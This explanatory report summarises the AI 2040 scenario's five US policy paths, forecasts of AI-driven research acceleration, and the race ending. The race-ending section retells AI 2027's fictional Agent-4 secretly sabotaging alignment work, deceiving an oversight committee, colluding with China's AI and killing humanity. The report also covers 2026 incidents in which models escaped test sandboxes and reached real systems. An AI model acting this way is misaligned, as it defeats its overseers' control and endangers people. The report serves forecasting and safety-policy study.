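# The AI Futures Project's Five Scenarios for the AI Revolution (AI 2040)

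## What the AI Futures Project published, and the terms it uses

*AI 2040*, in full *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a scenario about how governments might handle superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a small American research nonprofit, published it online on 9 July 2026. Its six authors tell a fictional history year by year from 2027 to 2040. The story branches in 2029, when the US government can take one of five paths. It can slow AI down under a deal with China that inspectors check (Plan A), sabotage China's AI programme (Plan B), slow down for a few months with no deal (Plan C), race ahead (Plan D) or seek a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI (Plan S). The authors recommend Plan A and give it most of their pages, with a short scenario for each of the other four.

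### Models, compute and alignment

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, a list of numbers that determine how it responds. To train a model, a company runs it on enormous amounts of text and practice tasks while software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its results. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Inference means running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a job. The weights are data, so a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Under Plan A, companies publish nearly all their research, but the weights stay secret.

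Compute is computing power, meaning the chips and how long they run. The AI Futures Project measures it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Compute gives governments something physical to control. Software can cross a border in seconds, but the chips come from a handful of factories and sit in data centres that use enough electricity to be noticed, as Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for the Japanese AI consultancy TIMEWELL. Governments can also forbid new training while still letting the public use existing models, which is how they begin in both Plan A and Plan S.

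Alignment means getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people intend. Developers cannot write goals directly into a model's weights, so they reward good behaviour in training and hope that the model learns the right goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, argued in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from the summer of 2026, that some failures of this method stay hidden. A capable model with the wrong goals, he said, might understand its situation and conceal those goals until it no longer needed to. A misaligned takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with unintended goals gain lasting control over humanity. Aligned AI can still be dangerous because it follows somebody. Power concentration is the outcome in which a person or small group gains lasting control over society by commanding the most capable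 AI.

Both dangers grow with the speed of AI progress, and the authors expect that speed to come from AI research itself. Once AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and the resulting rapid progress is called an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo treats AI research as the pivotal job because once AI had taken it over, any breakthrough still missing elsewhere, such as one needed to handle politics, would arrive sooner. The authors think that this loop, if left alone, would take AI from automating the coding to superintelligence in about a year.

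### The group and its two scenarios

The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. Kokotajlo used to work on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI, and he called for more openness from the leading AI companies when he left. Several of his colleagues are forecasters, including Eli Lifland, who ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Romeo Dean, who forecasts the production and use of AI chips. Another colleague, Thomas Larsen, did research on AI safety and then founded the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned on the subject.

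The group became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and sets off an intelligence explosion late that year. The story then splits into a race ending, in which AI takes over, and a slowdown ending, which the group summed up at the time in *Our first project* as utopia "(sort of)". The group has since become more pessimistic about the slowdown ending. On the front page of *AI 2040*, it writes that it had predicted either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

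*AI 2027* found a large audience. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Kokotajlo told the national-security publication Lawfare that its success led the group to attempt another big scenario. *AI 2027* aimed only to be accurate and explicitly made no recommendation. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040* to make one, and the launch post is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of".

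The credits list Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, in that order. Hamamoto notes that Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, though press coverage tends to lead with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo supplied many of the core ideas and wrote a large share of the main text. Greenblatt is the only one of the six not on the group's staff list. Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also contributed some passages. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, he says he stayed off the author list partly because he had written less this time and partly to have more freedom to discuss the result.

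The scenario is available as a website or a 90-page PDF, with 17 supplements, including a list of frequently asked questions, on subjects from inspecting data centres to governing outer space. The authors keep revising all of it. In Alexander's launch-week post, the citizen's dividend (a payment that supports people after AI takes their jobs) starts at $25,000 a year in 2033, but in the text that Hamamoto read in October 2026 it starts at $45,000 in 2032. The latest revision he found in the authors' log was dated 23 September. Figures from the July coverage therefore need checking against the later text.

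### From 2027 to the fork

All five paths share the same first two years. In the chapter for 2027, "The Writing on the Wall", America has a human workforce and a workforce of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that life in this part of the story is qualitatively similar to life in mid-2026. Software engineers are still numerous and well paid, though they spend much of the day managing agents, and no company has fully automated coding.

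By 2028, the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. According to a summary by SmarterX, a company that covers AI for marketers, most white-collar professions now involve managing AI agents, and power is gathering around the president and a handful of technology executives. AI's effects on jobs make it the biggest issue of the presidential election, and the candidates settle on rival plans for dealing with it.

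Astral Codex Ten describes the dilemma facing the new president who takes office in 2029. A series of alarming AI releases has convinced the government that it is losing control of events, but its analysts insist that if America slows down alone, China will continue and gain a dangerous advantage. The five paths are different responses to this dilemma. A president can accept the race, slow down only as far as the American lead allows, extend that lead by damaging China, or agree with China that neither will race.

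Kokotajlo expects events to move a bit faster than they do in this opening, and some of the politics it describes had already begun by the autumn of 2026. Hamamoto records that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in late July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, and that Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. These events make the 2028 chapter more believable, though they don't show that AI will decide an election.

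### The five paths

Kokotajlo's interview and Hamamoto's guide together give the following picture of what happens after the fork.

| Path and its names | What the United States does | What China does | Outcome the authors expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: "Verified Slowdown" | Proposes an international deal, admits foreign inspectors to its data centres, pauses training, then resumes research slowly and in the open | Accepts, on the same terms | Superintelligence waits until 2040. Done well, the plan probably avoids loss of control and extreme power concentration, but significant risk remains |
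| Plan B: "Fight China" or "Sabotage" | Merges the major American AI projects into one under the president, sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | Cannot verify American restraint, and escalates in turn | A high risk of war. By 2031 the president faces a choice between handing power to AI systems and escalating further |
| Plan C: "Burn the Lead" or "The Slowdown" | Slows down for a few months and spends part of its lead on safety | Insists on checking American compliance, meets a refusal and closes the gap | Too little time for the safety work. Better than Plan D, but still a bad plan |
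| Plan D: "Race to ASI" or "The Race" | Regulates lightly while its companies automate AI research as fast as they can | Competes, and comes to fear American domination | Superintelligence by early 2031. The companies probably lose control of it, and dictatorship and world war are further dangers |
| Plan S: "Shut it all down" or "Shutdown" | Seeks a global moratorium on more capable AI | Agrees | Progress slows at least tenfold, but the moratorium could well collapse within a decade or so into a new race |

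Most of the paths have two names because the diagram on the website and the chapter titles in the PDF's appendix differ. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The names are easy to confuse. "The Slowdown" is Plan C, the short pause without a deal, while "Verified Slowdown" is Plan A. *AI 2027* also has a slowdown ending, and *AI 2040* refers readers to it for how Plan C ends.

In plans B, C and D, Washington may well try to negotiate with Beijing before it settles into conflict or a race. In Kokotajlo's account, the talks fail each time because the United States will not let China verify that America is keeping its side of the bargain, which China finds unacceptable. The choice among the five plans therefore depends largely on an earlier decision about whether to admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres. Plans A and S are available only to a president who is willing to do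 so. This is an awkward basis for the scheme, since a US government could sincerely want a slowdown and still end up on Plan C.

The five scenarios do not cover every possibility. Kokotajlo says there are too many conceivable deals to fit into one flowchart. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that the government never simply takes over the AI companies in any of the scenarios, although it has legal tools to do so and angry voters might reward it. Plan B comes close, because the president ends up in ultimate control of a merged national project, but the purpose of that merger is to compete with China. The scenarios omit the real possibility of a takeover in response to public anger at the companies, perhaps alongside a deal with China.

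The lettering comes from Greenblatt, who in 2025 set out five plans for dealing with the risk of misaligned AI, ranked by how much political and institutional support each would have and therefore how much time it would allow. His Plan A assumed strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secured a lead of one to three years, and in Plan C the leading company used up a lead of two to nine months. Plan D left the work to a small team inside a company with limited compute, and Plan E involved almost no dedicated effort. He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

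*AI 2040* keeps Greenblatt's scale but turns its plans into choices for a president. Plan B became a campaign of sabotage. Plan E appears only in a supplement, as the label for a race in which the companies spend less than 1% of their resources on safety. The plans run alphabetically from more time for safety to less, except for Plan S, which has no counterpart among Greenblatt's five. Its letter would put it at the bottom of the scale, but *AI 2040* says it might even be better than Plan A.

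### A recommendation that contains predictions

The AI Futures Project's front page presents plans B, C, D and S as the main ways the United States could respond, or fail to respond, to superintelligence. Each path starts from an American decision, and the authors then work out what would follow. The August 2026 coverage from 80,000 Hours introduced the fork under the heading "AI 2040's five possible futures", which is a fair enough label but wrongly suggests five forecasts.

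They make the same distinction within Plan A. "Plan A is primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", they write. They recommend only carrying out the plan. The effects they describe once governments have adopted it, from economic growth to progress in alignment research, are predictions that readers can hold them to. They think Plan A is unlikely to happen and Plan D is the most likely path. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

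The team treats China's behaviour as a prediction. Alexander says that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to act as it plausibly would, including by trying to thwart America when it has reason to. China's acceptance of the deal was therefore one of the points that the team spent the most time trying to justify. The team itself doubts that Washington would ever choose Plan A, so raising that doubt doesn't contradict it. But anyone who doubts that Beijing would accept the deal is disputing one of the team's forecasts, and the plan fails if Beijing refuses.

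The AI Futures Project wrote its policy proposal as a story to put it through a test it calls scenario scrutiny, in which an advocate of a policy tries to write a detailed and plausible sequence of events where the policy succeeds. The group claims that most AI policy proposals fail this test because the writer finds a step that nobody would take, or a side effect that the short version left out. It says few people attempt the exercise because advocates would rather not discover problems in their own favourite policies, and writing out a rival's policy in such detail is a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. It compares the exercise to the US military's war games over Taiwan, where the future is just as uncertain and planners still learn something by working through the moves.

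Alexander uses the scenario more modestly, as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining scheme, voters can ask whether that politician has any idea of where AI will ultimately lead, and whether that outcome is as good as Plan A.

The AI-policy commentator Séb Krier, whose critique Hamamoto summarises, argued that a scenario locks in its assumptions and makes a sequence of events look more coherent than it is. The authors replied within days of publication, but the points that Hamamoto reports from their reply concern the substance of Plan A: that it leaves room to learn by trying, that it spreads power, and that it does not nationalise the companies. Krier has a good point about the form. Writing a plan out step by step can show that one step does not follow from the last, but not that the starting conditions are right, and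 a smooth narrative may discourage readers from questioning them. All five paths in *AI 2040* assume that AI will be able to take over AI research in about 2030 if no government steps in, and that date is the starting condition that matters most.

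## How fast AI would improve if nobody intervened

AI researchers work in a cycle. They think of a change to how a model learns, write the code, run an experiment to see whether the change helps, and use the result to choose what to try next. AI systems already write much of the code. In *AI 2040*'s default timeline, they take over the rest of the cycle in 2030, and the intelligence explosion begins.

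### The loop and what limits it

Automation speeds up the cycle in two ways. A company can run many copies of an AI researcher at all hours. Better AI also has better research taste, or judgement about which experiments are worth running, so it learns more from each one. In the AI Futures Model, the group's quantitative model of AI progress, coding automation leads up to the automated coder, and research taste then speeds up progress further.

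Several things slow the loop. Every experiment needs compute, and a company that doubles its research staff without buying chips halves the computing power available to each researcher. Some experiments take weeks no matter how many researchers there are. A better algorithm also doesn't improve the AI workforce until the company trains a new model with it. The group overlooked that last delay until the summer of 2026. When Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added it in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), very fast takeoffs became less likely.

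Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the independent AI evaluation group METR, boiled the loop down to a few lines of mathematics in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His central equation amounts to this:

growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))ᵃ × Cᵏ ÷ Sᵇ

S is software efficiency, or how much capability a developer gets from each unit of compute. L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so their effort goes twice as far at f = 0.5 and a hundred times as far at f = 0.99. The exponent a is small, however, because researchers can do little without chips. Kwa gives labour between 12% and 35% of the combined weight and compute the rest. If a is 0.25, ten times the labour makes research only 1.8 times as fast. The formula divides by Sᵇ because improvements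 get harder to find. As C and S grow, f rises, so improvements in AI speed up further research.

With a fixed number of chips and staff, this loop slows down. Even at the most favourable end of Kwa's ranges, automation speeds up research in proportion to S to the power 0.23, while the difficulty of the next improvement rises with S to the power 0.3 or more. Progress in his model is still very fast, but only because chips and staff keep growing for other reasons. Kwa deliberately chose conservative assumptions and did not model research taste as a separate factor. He grants that takeoff could be faster than his model implies if superhuman taste makes AI development vastly more efficient. The forecast of a one-year takeoff therefore depends heavily on how good AI becomes at choosing experiments, which is harder to measure than coding ability.

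### The default milestones

*AI 2040* gives its default dates in the chapter on Plan D, in which the government leaves the race alone. The dates and research multipliers below come from Hamamoto's summary of that chapter. The last column shows how long a year of today's software research would take at each multiplier.

| Milestone | What it means | Date | Research multiplier | Time to do a year of today's research |
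|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Early 2030 | 5 | 10 weeks |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Mid-2030 | 25 | 2 weeks |
| Top-expert-level AI | AI matches or surpasses the best human experts in every field | Late 2030 | 250 | A day and a half |
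| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI far outperforms the best humans at AI research | Late 2030 | 2,000 | 4 hours 23 minutes |
| Superintelligence | AI far outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task | Early 2031 | 10,000 | 53 minutes |

The method behind such dates appears in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the 2025 scenario. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long humans without AI would need to reach the next milestone if training compute stayed the same. They then asked how much the AI available at the time would speed that work up. Getting from a superhuman coder, which is slightly stronger than an automated coder, to a superhuman AI researcher would take four years of human-only work in their median case. (They also allowed a 15% chance that it would take no time at all.)

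With a constant multiplier of 5, those four years shrink to almost ten months. If the multiplier climbs steadily from 5 to 25, they shrink to about five months, which fits the gap between early and mid-2030. But the forecasters' 80% interval ran from 1.5 to ten years of human-only work, so with the same rising multiplier the step could take from less than two months to a year.

The research multiplier measures only the speed of progress in AI software. A multiplier of 250 doesn't mean that the AI is 250 times as capable or that factories make chips 250 times as fast, and a three-year drug trial would still take three years. The multiplier also differs from staff productivity, because research speed depends on compute too. In Kwa's equation, if *a* is 0.25, a company would need more than eight times the labour to make research 1.7 times as fast. Leaving out hardware makes the forecast cautious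 in one respect. Lifland and Halstead both expect AI to speed up chip design as well, and both adjust their personal takeoff forecasts to allow for it.

### Why the default year is 2030

In *AI 2027*, the same takeoff happened three years earlier. Hamamoto attributes the later date to the outlook of a different author. When the group began writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo thought there was a roughly even chance that things would go that fast or faster. Larsen gave the same odds to a takeoff by 2030 when he started *AI 2040*. The group wanted its scenarios to cover different parts of its uncertainty. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

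When the group finished *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence, which the group treats as roughly the same as top-expert-level AI, was 2028. His co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. On the front page of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project says only that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems "within the next 1 to 10 years".

The forecasts have also moved in both directions. The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Progress then picked up, and in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was METR's time horizon, the length of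 the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Kokotajlo now estimated that it was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

In August the group switched its preferred measure to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In his rough version of the calculation, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, guessed that an automated coder would correspond to 20, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Going from an excess of 1 to an excess of 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which again gives mid-2028. Hamamoto reports that at the Senate hearing on 30 September, Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would automate the whole research process by the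 end of 2028 at about 50%.

### How *AI 2027*'s predictions have held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The group's forecast for OpenAI's revenue was close, at $18 billion a year against an actual figure of about $20 billion, though the company's valuation lagged the forecast. The group badly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of coding problems. It expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. The result for METR's time horizon depends on which forecast one uses. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had published, which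 contained an error.

The forecast's most important error was about the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. By February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this speedup had been much smaller in early 2025 than they had believed when they wrote the scenario. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the beginning of the story, which put the speedup most of a year behind the scenario.

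The 65% figure also depends on the averaging method. Averaging the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the two consider this a worse measure. In August, with more data, the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The August review also recorded a wrong political prediction. In the story, China pulls its AI companies together into a national project by mid-2026, but it had not done so. The forecasters chose these metrics themselves, but they published their failures and a spreadsheet of every prediction, and few others in this field have let their forecasts be checked this way.

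### AI doing AI research in late 2026

The best evidence on the loop came out four months after *AI 2040*. From August to October 2026, a METR team worked inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. The team tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

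The estimate has serious weaknesses. It relies on an index that merges many benchmarks into one score, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on that index have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Other analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can't determine which figure is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, according to the disclosure at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

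Anthropic has also published evidence of acceleration, a graph showing how the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation has changed over time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calculates that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in late 2027 if those trends continued. The graph is weaker evidence than METR's estimate, though, because AI can take over a task without finishing it any faster.

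There is also early evidence on research taste, which Kwa's model leaves out. In the August update from Lifland and colleagues, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with verifiable answers. These results led Lifland to expect slightly faster progress in research taste. Researchers in a real laboratory also have to decide which questions deserve months of work, and these tasks may not capture that.

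The METR report changed the group's forecasts more than anything else. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the loop five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of top-expert-level AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

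So *AI 2040*'s calendar is out of date by its authors' own forecast. In the story, a president chooses among the five paths in 2029, before anyone has built an automated coder. Under the November forecast, AI would have taken over AI research before then, perhaps two years earlier. Lifland and colleagues responded by calling for development to stop or slow substantially now, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

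Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, shared their alarm. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly causing the speedup. Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed this threshold already, and that a naive extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic had told investors only that it might cross the threshold imminently.

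### The case for a slower takeoff

Faster coding does not necessarily speed up research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers were getting more than twice as much done, if the new code was as good as the old, though he noted that others at METR disagreed. One reader replied that easier coding may let a company test more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. In that case much of the extra code would be wasted, and output per researcher would have grown far less than the amount of code.

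People may also overrate their own gains. In a May 2026 survey of AI use (METR, 2026), respondents reported a median speed-up of 3 times but said the value of their work had increased by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR tentatively doubted that even these gains were as large as reported. One of the November methods extrapolates from this kind of self-report.

Kwa's simplified model describes a possible slower path, in which AI never automates the last few research tasks, those tasks slow down everything else, and superhuman research taste never arrives to speed up the work. Even so, AI does 99% of AI research by about 2032, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The 99% mark comes after 2036 only if Kwa assumes both that automation is slow and that software improvements become much harder to find. If he is right about the bottlenecks and chips and staff keep growing, *AI 2040*'s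 default could therefore come a few years later, but not decades.

A longer delay would probably require slower growth in research staff and compute. Kwa assumes that each year until 2029, research staff double and compute grows 2.6-fold, and that growth in both then slows sharply. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect a similar slowdown. If AI hasn't automated most research by about 2030, progress would slow, and the date could be much later. In August, Halstead still saw a 20% chance that nobody would have built an automated coder by 2035. Kwa also complained that changing just one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model has eight parameters.

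The group largely conceded that last point. The troublesome parameter controls how METR's time horizon grows, and in August the forecasters acknowledged that using it to predict when the automated coder would arrive had "huge weaknesses" and gave most weight to coding uplift instead. On bottlenecks, the AI Futures Project had already offered a thought experiment in a May 2025 post, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. It suggested that if a company's research would suffer badly from much slower employees, it should gain a great deal from much faster ones. The comparison is suggestive but inconclusive, because a shortage of chips could make the gain far smaller than the loss.

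The November update contains a better reply. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent trend in research taste in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, and still got a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. A sceptic therefore has to explain why progress would fall below its current pace, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would cause this within the next year. But the recent trend is short and comes largely from one company. The group's methods also gave median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, a wide spread for a forecast of something so close.

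Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, accepts the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move such dates a great deal. He therefore rejects any plan that works only if the decisive events happen after 2027, or only if they happen sooner.

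## Plan D: American companies race to superintelligence

Plan D is what happens if the president leaves the AI companies alone. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the D can stand for "do nothing" or "default". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz writes that the world was on this path before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in 2026, and mostly still is.

In a supplement comparing the plans, Lifland defines Plan D as a race through the intelligence explosion at nearly maximum speed, in which AI projects devote "a nonzero but small percentage of resources to safety (at least 1%)". Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimate that this would allow 200 researcher-years of safety work and 500,000 H100-equivalent-years of computing (one is a single H100 chip running for a year). Plan A would provide 5,000 times as much research and 200,000 times as much computing.

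### From light regulation to superintelligence

The Plan D chapter opens with the president promising "light-touch AI regulation to prioritize AI innovation". The big companies then automate their research as fast as they can, racing one another as well as China, and call it "responsible scaling". They disclose little beyond a long model card for each new model, describing its abilities and the company's tests, and briefings for the executive branch and outside auditors. The government's China policy is to reach superintelligence first.

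In Kokotajlo's account, the companies also help the government put AI in charge of military work, weapons design and robot factories, because Washington fears China will do the same. Superintelligence arrives in early 2031, about a year after the automated coder. *AI 2040* then refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027* for the rest of the story.

### *AI 2027*'s race ending

In the 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its Chinese rival, DeepCent, by two months. In September 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies of it, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. In training, OpenBrain rewarded Agent-4 mostly for succeeding at hard tasks. It also rewarded honesty, but it couldn't tell whether the model was honest or only appeared to be, except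 on a narrow range of checkable claims. Agent-4 comes to want to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects.

The safety team finds circumstantial evidence of this. Agent-4 gets better at some alignment work when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been putting some effort into sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, since a pause could give China the lead.

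Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 gains power and autonomy by giving officials excellent advice, and it makes sure the committee never sees alarming evidence. China, by now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the president that America shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees.

In 2028 Agent-5 warns the US military about terrifying new Chinese weapons, and the generals give it a larger role. China's AI gives a similar warning in Beijing. The two systems have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans. By the end of the year, AI-run factory zones are producing a million robots a month. A peace deal in 2029 replaces both systems with a jointly designed one that is supposed to serve everybody but serves only the two AIs that proposed it. In mid-2030 the new system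 finds people in the way of its expansion and kills almost all of them with biological weapons. If the same interval followed superintelligence under Plan D, the killing would happen in the second half of 2033.

### Humans lose control of the AI

Most of those details could change without affecting the argument behind them. Drawing on the scenario and on Kokotajlo's interview, one can set it out like this:

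1. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, so developers may get a model that has merely learned to look right, and they can't read its goals to check.
2. In an intelligence explosion, AI redesigns AI. People would be supervising a system based on methods that another AI invented the week before, and they wouldn't have understood that AI either.
3. They would have to rely on AI systems to explain the work, and a model with the wrong goals could mislead them.
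4. A company in a close race won't stop for ambiguous evidence.
5. By the time the evidence is clear, AI will control enough data centres, factories and weapons that people can no longer switch it off.

Kokotajlo also doubts that companies could fix each problem as it came up. He thinks making an AI aligned will take extra resources, including time, just as adding seat belts to a car costs money. If so, a company moving as fast as possible cannot build an aligned superintelligence.

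Several incidents in the summer of 2026 are relevant to the argument. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed its records of more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a further incident, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes.

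Anthropic at first blamed human error. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left a connection open, and the company argued that the models reasonably mistook real systems for simulated ones. The Decoder reports that one of the three models worked out that its target lay outside the exercise and stopped, which fits badly with that explanation. In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that this contradicted the company's explanation in July.

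So capable models sometimes violate limits that their developers care about to finish a task, and a developer with full access to the records can believe the wrong explanation for weeks. That supports the first step of the argument and partly supports the third. But the incidents are weak evidence of anything like Agent-4. The tests asked the models to hack, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions. Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to conceal their actions in its four cases. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases.

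Kokotajlo accepts that the OpenAI model was probably pursuing a short-term goal of scoring well on the test. Hugging Face was puzzled that its attacker went after cybersecurity datasets and ignored anything worth stealing. Kokotajlo expects more ambitious failures once companies train models on longer jobs, such as running a business for a year. His extrapolation is reasonable, but nothing that happened in 2026 tests it.

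Other critics doubt that even a superintelligence could take over. The technology writer Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who don't. *AI 2027* has a good reply on the politics. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, since officials already want what it is offering. Lee's doubt applies more strongly to the story's economy of robots and factories, which doubles in less than a year. Single industries have grown that fast, but the whole human economy takes about twenty years to double.

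Monitoring could also be easier than it is in the story. Agent-4 thinks in a machine language that neither people nor older models can follow, and its copies act as one. A company whose models still reasoned in readable text would have a better chance of catching them misbehaving. The committee might also have seen stronger evidence, and it would have stopped Agent-4 if two members had voted differently. One of *AI 2040*'s six authors puts the chance of losing control under Plan D at about 40%, well below the other five estimates, but even that risk is hardly an argument for the plan.

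### The AI obeys, and its commander takes power

Suppose that the companies solve alignment completely, and superintelligence does exactly what its owners intend. A misaligned takeover would then be off the table, but somebody would still be giving the orders. The authors' case that this person could become a dictator rests on four claims:

1. Between one and three companies will have superintelligence before anyone else does.
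2. A handful of people, or a single person, will choose its values and direct its work behind closed doors.
3. Rulers have always needed other people to work, fight and administer, and those people could refuse. A ruler with superintelligence and robots won't need them.
4. Someone in that position will be tempted to take over, and nobody will be able to stop them.

The AI Futures Project adds that the leader wouldn't even have to think of taking over the world. The superintelligences would present options for what to do next, and some of those would amount to a takeover. Good alignment makes this danger worse in one way, because a perfectly obedient AI will never refuse an order, while a soldier might.

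Power could start to concentrate long before robot armies exist. Kokotajlo expects many voters in 2028 to get their news through chatbots, whose makers could tilt an election without leaving proof. He cites a recent experiment in which researchers asked Claude to help someone choose between a job they would enjoy and a better-paid one. Claude was more likely to favour the better-paid job when it was at Anthropic than when it was at OpenAI. The effect was modest, and nothing in his account suggests Anthropic intended it, but it shows that a chatbot can favour its maker without users noticing.

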